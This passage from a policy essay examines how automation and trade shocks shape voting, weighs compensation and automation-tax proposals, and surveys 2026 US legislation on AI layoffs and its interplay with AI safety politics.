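Import competition had political effects much like those of robots. *Importing Political Polarization?* (Autor, Dorn and colleagues, 2020) compared a congressional district where Chinese imports had threatened many jobs (the 75th percentile) with one where they had threatened few (the 25th). Between 2002 and 2010, the chance of electing a Republican rose by 11.8 percentage points more in the district with high exposure, a difference that is barely statistically significant. The Republican vote share did not clearly rise. Republicans gained seats because they won more close races, though they won fewer by large margins.

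High exposure helped conservative Republicans in counties where most people of voting age were non-Hispanic white. In the other counties, it raised the chance of electing a liberal Democrat by 21.5 percentage points between 2002 and 2016. Moderate Democrats lost ground in both groups of counties. Republicans gained overall because most districts have a white majority. Autor and colleagues warn that dividing the data this way increases the risk of chance findings, and they call their evidence as a whole strong but not definitive.

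Chinese imports had been surging since 2001, but they had little effect on which party won seats until 2010, when the conservative Tea Party movement was at its height. Economic losses may have shifted seats only once a political movement could make use of them.

### People who fear displacement and people who experience it

Displaced workers are not necessarily the ones who turn to the populist right. In *The Declining Middle*, Kurer (2020) used surveys that followed the same people over time in three rich democracies and found that support for conservative and right-wing populist parties came from a sense of falling behind other groups, not from poverty. In an earlier conference paper with the same title, based on data from Germany, Switzerland and the United Kingdom, Kurer found that this support faded once people left their routine jobs, whether they moved to something better or worse.

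*The "Losers of Automation"*, a study of European voters, found that people who said they were just coping on their income were more likely to support the radical right if they faced a higher risk of automation. People in real hardship were more likely to be politically apathetic, according to a summary by the research institute IFOW. Haeusermann (2019) argues in *Dualization and electoral realignment* that unemployment and insecure jobs are most common among service workers, who mostly do not vote, and that right-wing populism draws its support mainly from manufacturing workers with more secure jobs.

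It is less certain that losing a job makes people stop voting. Many service workers may never have voted regularly, and *The "Losers of Automation"* uses surveys that questioned each person only once, so it cannot show how they behaved before they fell into hardship. Kurer's evidence on people who stay in threatened jobs is stronger because it follows the same individuals over time.

If Kurer is right, a technology can change an election while displacing few people, so the number of layoffs would be a poor predictor of the political reaction. Suppose a town has 1,000 routine workers and 100 of them lose their jobs. If 5% of the other 900 switch to a populist party out of fear, the party gains 45 votes. Even if 20% of the displaced workers switched too, they would add only 20.

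Office workers may react like factory workers. *Shrinking and shouting* argues that routine workers in both offices and factories are numerous and have the means to take part in politics. Most clerks whose work is exposed to AI still have their jobs, so they resemble Kurer's threatened workers more than displaced ones. But much of the evidence above concerns factories, and clerks may not respond to the same parties.

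### Why trade and immigrants get the blame

The labourers of 1830 attacked threshing machines on local farms, where everyone knew whose work the machines had replaced. The cause of a job loss is now often harder to see, for example when a firm closes because a competitor has better machines.

However, in a 2014 poll cited by Frey and colleagues, more than a third of unemployed Americans who were able to work named automation as a main reason they had no job. In a survey experiment by Chaudoin and Mangini (2021), Americans put more weight on redistribution when told that automation at home had caused job losses, and much more weight on tariffs when told that the cause was globalisation. When the researchers stressed that the machines came from abroad, people moved towards regulation. Politicians who blame foreigners for job losses can therefore expect more support for trade barriers, even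 where machines caused much of the job loss.

Voters' choices also depend on what the parties offer. IFOW notes that most mainstream parties are optimistic about technology, while the radical right promises a return to an imagined past. *Shrinking and shouting* likewise argues that right-wing populist parties have noticed how many votes they could win from routine workers and appeal to those workers' fears.

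Weaker trade unions may be part of the explanation. Stanig, one of the researchers on the European study, told PsyPost that he suspected this but had not yet tested it. Evidence on CNC machine tools gives the idea some support. In the American South, where fewer workers belonged to unions, CNC reduced confidence in institutions more than elsewhere. It also reduced union membership there, by 15 percentage points among metalworkers for each 10 points of exposure. But the South was also changing parties over civil rights in those years, so unions may not explain the difference.

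Unions have not always opposed automation. *Adapt or Resist?* (Parker, 2022) argues that how American unions responded to it between 1950 and 1975 depended on how many different occupations they represented. Unions could sometimes bargain over who got the new work, as when an arbitrator ruled that a car company could not keep its toolmakers out of programming. Workers without a union cannot bargain this way and may express their complaints by voting instead.

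Autor and colleagues also discuss economic models in which a shock leads some people to identify less with their class and more with their nation or ethnic group. These people then want more protection from foreign competition and may want less redistribution. A simpler explanation is that groups compete harder for public money when local tax revenue falls. The opposite reactions in white and non-white areas fit both explanations, and the data cannot separate them.

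Resentment could be stronger when newcomers fill the new jobs. Frey and colleagues write that automation creates work "for a different breed of worker". In places that lost factories to Chinese imports, immigrants and young people took many of the jobs that came later. A laid-off furniture maker who sees immigrants working at the new clinic might conclude that they replaced him, even though none of them took his old job.

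That is an inference, and none of these studies tests it. The timing counts against resentment of entrants as the main cause, because the effect should then have grown as more of them arrived. Republicans had already gained seats in the exposed districts by 2010, before most of the replacement jobs appeared, and the effect was about as large in 2016, when many more entrants had arrived. Entrants might still help to explain why the effect lasted after local employment had recovered.

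### Whether compensation softens the reaction

Chaudoin and Mangini's results suggest that people see redistribution as a suitable response to automation. But someone can favour redistribution in a survey and still vote for a populist after receiving it.

Unemployment benefits and retraining courses do nothing for a clerk who still has her job but expects it to lose pay and standing. Kurer therefore suggests, though only as a possible interpretation of the findings, that traditional welfare policy may do little to stop the rise of right-wing populism. A policy that protected people in threatened jobs, such as the guarantee that West Coast longshoremen won in 1960, might work better.

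Trade Adjustment Assistance reached only a minority of the workers who lost their jobs to Chinese imports, so the American reaction to those imports does not show that compensation fails. A better test would compare how similar places voted after receiving different amounts of help. Researchers could do this by adapting Hyman's comparison of lenient and strict investigators.

Money for compensation may be easier to find after automation than after a surge of imports. Colantone, another researcher on the European study, points out in Bocconi's summary that import competition ruined whole industrial districts, whereas firms that adopt robots tend to be successful. Governments could tax some of these firms' gains to support the regions and workers that lose out.

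The Swing riots suggest that the chance of other work may matter more than benefits in preventing unrest. England had poor relief in 1830, and labourers still rioted. However, the relief system was under growing strain, and Caprettini and Voth did not have enough data to tell whether more generous parishes had fewer riots.

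## What uneven transitions mean for AI policy

In March 2026, 70% of Americans told the Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) that AI would reduce the number of jobs available to people, up from 56% eleven months earlier. Only 7% expected it to increase the number. That month Blue Rose Research (2026), a polling firm, found that 79% of voters were concerned that the government had no plan to protect workers from AI job losses. The same share were concerned that young people would find fewer openings.

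The right policy depends on who gets the new jobs. If displaced workers can get them with some help, training and wage insurance may be enough. If the jobs go mostly to young people and newcomers, as they did in towns that lost factories to Chinese imports, existing workers need other income or more time. If employers mainly stop hiring beginners, help that starts only after a layoff won't reach the people affected.

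### What people want governments to do

Learning about automation doesn't reliably make people want more help for workers. Three experiments by the political scientist Baobao Zhang made people more aware of automation at work but did not raise support for policies that prepare workers for new technology, according to the Berkman Klein Center's *No Rage Against Machines* (2019). In *Rage Against the Machine?* (2024), Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia studied 1,041 working-age British adults and had some of them use generative AI. Those who used it felt no more at risk than the others and liked the technology better, yet they were more supportive of progressive social policy. So people may favour help for workers without fearing for their own jobs.

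Most policies get support in surveys that don't make people choose between them. In a survey of 1,035 Australians, Churchill, Vromen and Ruppanner found that those worried about displacement supported a basic income, taxes on technology companies and more training, though not limits on working hours. Because respondents could support several policies at once, we can infer little about their priorities. When Americans had to choose, they preferred a jobs guarantee to a basic income, according to Ramamurti in *How Americans Feel About a World Without Paid Work*.

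There is some survey evidence that workers who fear for their jobs would rather slow the technology down than receive compensation, and that people who fear AI in particular are less keen on retraining. Reluctance to retrain would be reasonable for a 55-year-old clerk who doubts that any course would lead to a job.

### The economic case for slowing automation

Economists have usually defended taxes on automation as a way to share its gains more fairly. Beraja and Zorzi (2024), in *Inefficient Automation*, argue that firms can automate too fast even when judged on efficiency alone. Their argument depends on displaced workers needing time to change occupation and being unable to borrow easily against the higher pay they expect afterwards.

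Suppose a machine reduces a clerk's pay by $10,000 over the next two years and later produces gains worth $11,000, after discounting at the market interest rate. The firm buys the machine. But a clerk who has run out of savings may value $10,000 now as much as $13,000 later, so she would be worse off even if she eventually received the whole $11,000. In the simple version of the model, the government can make displaced workers better off without harming anyone else by both taxing automation and influencing how many workers change occupation.

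The argument doesn't apply if displaced workers can move into new jobs at once, because they then have no temporary drop in income to cover by borrowing. It also applies poorly to people whose incomes never recover. A 58-year-old who will not work again has no future pay to borrow against, so the case for helping him is mainly about fairness.

Beraja and Zorzi fitted a more detailed version to American wages since 1980. Without a tax, firms take 16 years to complete half of the automation, and under the best policy they take 22. That policy gives workers in the automated occupations the equivalent of 0.80% more consumption. Other workers lose 0.19% and new generations lose 0.08%, but total welfare rises by 0.20%.

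In *Should Robots be Taxed?*, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2017) propose a similar tax for a different reason. In their model, routine workers already in the labour force can no longer retrain, while young people still choose their skills. A robot tax narrows the pay gap between routine and other workers, which makes it easier to redistribute income. A permanent tax would weaken young people's incentive to learn non-routine skills, so it should end once the older generation has retired. The tax rates for their model come from VoxEU.

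| | Beraja and Zorzi | Guerreiro and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| First decade | Rises from 5% to 7% | 7% |
| Second decade | Falls gradually | 3% |
| Third decade | About zero from year 25 | 1%, then zero |
| Reason for the tax | Displaced workers move slowly and cannot borrow | Existing routine workers cannot retrain |

Both taxes give incumbent workers more time. The case for the second also depends on much of the adjustment coming from young people choosing other work, as happened in Germany. *Optimal Gradualism* (Lehr and Restrepo, 2024) applies similar reasoning to trade and concludes that Colombia should have opened its markets more gradually in 1990.

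Fast change may also overwhelm the services that help people move. *Too fast to adjust* (2026) models displaced workers who share a limited number of retraining places, so a faster transition creates a longer queue and more people give up on work. Someone displaced at the peak imposes a loss on the others in the queue worth 1.29 years of average earnings, compared with 0.46 years for someone displaced five years later. At average earnings of $50,000 a year, these losses are about $64,500 and $23,000. In the model, shortening the transition by about 70% is worthwhile only if full adoption brings a further productivity gain of at least 7.2%.

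That result supports adding training places as much as it supports slowing adoption. If a government can double the number of places before the layoffs begin, it has less reason to delay the technology. The calculation also assumes that the courses lead to jobs, and evaluations of American retraining differ on how often they do.

### Objections to an automation tax

Slowing automation means giving up some of what the machines would have produced. A classic result by Diamond and Mirrlees holds that governments should not tax goods that firms use in production, even when their other taxes are imperfect. Guerreiro and colleagues reply in VoxEU that the result requires taxing different types of worker at different rates even when they earn the same income, which no real tax system can do. But their argument depends on the accuracy of its forecasts. If AI raises productivity much more than earlier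 automation did, each year of delay means giving up more output.

Deciding what to tax is also hard. Customs officers can count robots, but an AI subscription is harder to classify because one firm may use it to help its customer service staff and another to replace them. In the Dutch firms, only spending on automation harmed workers, so a tax that also covered computers would discourage a good deal of harmless investment. In *Do robots dream of paying taxes?*, Christie finds simple versions of a robot tax easy to dismiss but thinks the idea is still worth debating.

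*The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) is more hopeful that tax authorities could measure automation, because they can demand payroll and purchasing records. Its case for a tax is that laid-off workers spend less, which hurts other firms. If automating a task reduces spending by ℓ and N firms share the market equally, the firm that automates bears only ℓ/N of the loss, so the tax should be

ℓ × (1 − 1/N)

With ten firms and a loss of $1,000, the tax is $900. Displaced workers who quickly find similar pay keep spending, so the tax should be small where that happens. *The AI Layoff Trap* also points out that returning the revenue to firms would not compensate displaced workers.

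Competition between countries is a further problem, and Beraja and Zorzi's model leaves it out. German car makers could find other work for their staff partly because they exported so much. A robot tax in Germany alone might have protected assemblers from robots, but they might then have lost their jobs when customers bought cars elsewhere. The problem is smaller for hairdressers and local hospitals, whose customers cannot easily go abroad, and greatest for call centres.

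A few governments have nevertheless taken small steps to discourage automation. According to Beraja and Zorzi, South Korea reduced its tax credits for investment in automation, and Nevada imposed an excise tax on autonomous vehicles. The American tax system as a whole, however, favours automation over labour.

### Policies and the evidence they need

As of December 2026, American states have passed laws about AI and jobs, while Congress has mostly introduced bills. GovAI's *How Congress Is Approaching AI’s Labor Market Impacts* counts six federal bills on the subject in the year to March 2026, and members have introduced several more since. Bills that have not passed will lapse when the new Congress meets in January.

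| Policy | Status in early December 2026 | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting AI layoffs | New York and Connecticut rules in force; California's begin in July 2027; federal bill not passed | Whether employers answer honestly, and where the workers go next |
| Training | Senator Mark Kelly's bill introduced in September 2026; not law | Whether trainees get jobs they would not have got anyway |
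| Longer unemployment benefits | Senator Ron Wyden's bill introduced in October 2026; not law | Whether extra time leads to better jobs |
| Wage insurance | Closed to new groups of workers since 2022 | Whether it works for younger people and in mass layoffs |
| Automation taxes | No general federal tax | A way to tell replacing workers from helping them |
| Steering AI towards new tasks | Mostly proposals | Whether existing workers get those tasks |
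| Limits on deployment | California law on automated dismissals signed in September 2026 | Whether workers use the extra time to move or retire |

Reporting requirements have made the most progress. The *AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act* (U.S. Congress, 2025), a bill by Republican Josh Hawley and Democrat Mark Warner, would make major companies and federal agencies report AI-related layoffs to the Department of Labor. The Senate sent it to committee in November 2025. Giella (2026) reports in *These states require companies to admit AI is taking your job* that a bipartisan group introduced a House version in June 2026.

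New York has already tried something similar. Since 2025 it has asked employers, on the form they use to announce mass layoffs, whether AI is a reason, and in the first year none said yes. Yet companies across the United States attributed 142,393 announced job cuts to AI between January and November 2026. New York has about 6% of American jobs, so if those cuts were spread evenly, roughly 8,500 would be there. Some employers may blame AI when speaking to investors but leave it off an official form, where a false answer could cause legal trouble.

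California's new law, SB 951, applies when AI or other automation "wholly or substantially" causes workers' displacement, according to Xinhua's *California governor signs laws to protect workers from AI risks* (2026). The state will publish a quarterly summary. Littler's *California Amends its WARN Act (Again)* (2026) notes that the law leaves the size thresholds for layoff notices unchanged, so employers can still cut a few jobs at a time without reporting them.

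These notices don't show what happens to the workers afterwards. A state could find out by linking the notices to the earnings records it already keeps for unemployment insurance, and by asking the workers' later employers what occupation each worker has and whether the job was new. That would produce the first real capture rate for AI layoffs, though it would still leave out graduates whom employers never hired. Warner expects his bill to show "where new opportunities are emerging", but a company's report on its own staff can show only the opportunities inside that company.

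Most of the federal proposals aim to help workers after they lose their jobs, and many would create training programmes, according to CBS News' *As AI layoff fears mount, lawmakers weigh a bigger safety net* (2026). Senator Mark Kelly's Make AI Work for Americans Act would use a fund financed by the AI industry to pay for training, paid work that leads to a credential, and a stronger safety net. His office's *Make AI Work for Americans Act* (2026) lists endorsements from trade unions and former officials, including Ramamurti, who reported the poll on a jobs guarantee.

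Wyden's bill would let unemployment benefits last 52 weeks once the unemployment rate reaches 8.5% (Blake, 2026, *Unemployment benefits would get boost under new bill linked to AI fears*). The usual maximum is now 26 weeks. The extra weeks would come when they are most useful, because losing a job hurts workers more in a recession. But AI could eliminate many clerical jobs while total unemployment stays at 5%, and those clerks would not get the extra weeks. A trigger based on how long workers from a given occupation take to find work would suit AI layoffs better.

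Compensation on the scale of the problem would be expensive. Beraja and Zorzi estimate that it would take wage supplements worth about $20,000 per worker to match what their automation tax does for people in automated occupations. For the 6.1 million Americans in highly exposed occupations with little capacity to adapt, that comes to

6.1 million × $20,000 = $122 billion

or more than 240 times what the country spends each year on training vouchers. The estimate comes from a model of earlier automation, so it is only a guide to the order of magnitude. But Equitable Growth's *Five policy planks to prepare U.S. workers for dislocation* (2026) argues that uncertainty about the size of AI job losses is no excuse for failing to help workers now. That is most convincing for measures like wage insurance, which cost little if few people lose their jobs.

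Daron Acemoglu, David Autor and Simon Johnson are among the economists who want to steer AI towards tools that help people do new tasks. Taxes could play a part. Acemoglu, Manera and Restrepo calculate that lower taxes on labour would increase employment much more than the uniform cuts in capital taxes between 2000 and 2018 did. However, more jobs and new tasks do not necessarily help displaced workers, or even people already in the occupation, as Kogan and colleagues' tax records show. German factory workers got new tasks because their employers moved them into other posts, so a subsidy for AI tools that create new tasks might do more for existing workers if it required employers to offer them the work first.

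### Rules about jobs and rules about safety

Politicians increasingly discuss AI's effect on jobs alongside the risk of losing control of it, but the two problems call for different rules. In the open letter *Pacing the Frontier* (July 2026), more than 1,100 employees of AI companies asked the US government to back an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) that developers wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before letting a much stronger model help build the next one.

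A 90-day delay could give testers time to find a dangerous ability. It would do almost nothing for a payroll clerk, since the best policy in Beraja and Zorzi's model adds six years to the time firms take to complete half of the automation. Even a halt to new models would leave firms free to install the existing ones, and most American workplaces were not yet using AI. Conversely, a tax on office software would not stop a lab from training a dangerous model.

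Senator Bernie Sanders first campaigned on job losses and data centres, but he has since turned to the risk of human extinction, which he warned of in a December 2026 speech declaring AI a national emergency (Curi, 2026, *Bernie Sanders to declare AI a national emergency*). The declaration had no legal force. His Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. The bill had not advanced since it went to the Senate Commerce Committee in September (Gioino, 2026, *Bernie Sanders declared AI a national emergency*). Sanders plans to reintroduce it in January, when Democrats will control both chambers.

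Hawley also works on both issues. In addition to his work on the layoff-reporting bill, he has joined the Democrat Richard Blumenthal in pressing congressional leaders for a vote on a separate AI bill, according to Solender (2026), in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*.

### How job anger could affect safety rules

Nobody has tested how anger about jobs affects AI safety rules, so any answer is an argument rather than a finding.

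Anger over lost jobs could strengthen AI safety rules by winning support from voters who would not otherwise care about them. In *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey experiment in seven countries, respondents strongly supported regulating AI and generally put safety ahead of innovation. But people who support a rule do not necessarily vote on that basis, and a threat to their own jobs may make AI matter to them at an election. Fear of displacement can change votes even without large numbers of layoffs.

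The same anger could also push governments towards rules that are popular but serve neither purpose well. Voters passed 46 of 47 measures restricting data centres in the November 2026 elections, according to Giella (2026), in *Bernie Sanders Declares National Emergency Over AI, Demands Ban*. Such a measure may protect a town's water or electricity supply, but the town loses some construction jobs, and a local insurer can still replace clerks with software that runs in another state. If enough places passed similar measures, they could slow AI development, though developers might build in countries with weaker oversight instead.

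Job policies could displace safety rules if politicians and companies treat payments as a sufficient response to AI. Sanders has proposed paying Americans $1,000 a year from a government stake in AI companies. An AI company might well prefer paying into a fund like that one or Kelly's to having the government block a training run. Legislators could then tell voters that they had dealt with AI. But payments may not calm people who still have jobs and fear losing them, so the pressure for stricter rules could continue after the payments begin.

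Exaggerated forecasts are another risk. In 2025, Sanders's office warned that AI could eliminate nearly 100 million American jobs, hundreds of times the number of layoffs that companies had attributed to AI by late 2026. If losses on that scale do not occur, some voters may also stop believing warnings about losing control of AI, even though those warnings rest on separate evidence.

Committee rules could also favour bills on jobs over bills on safety. Sanders is due to lead the Senate committee on health, education, labour and pensions, which received the Hawley and Warner bill on layoff reporting in 2025. His own proposed ban on superintelligence went to the Commerce Committee. If the new Senate assigns the bills the same way, he can hold hearings on layoff reporting as soon as he likes, but he will have to persuade another chair to take up the ban.
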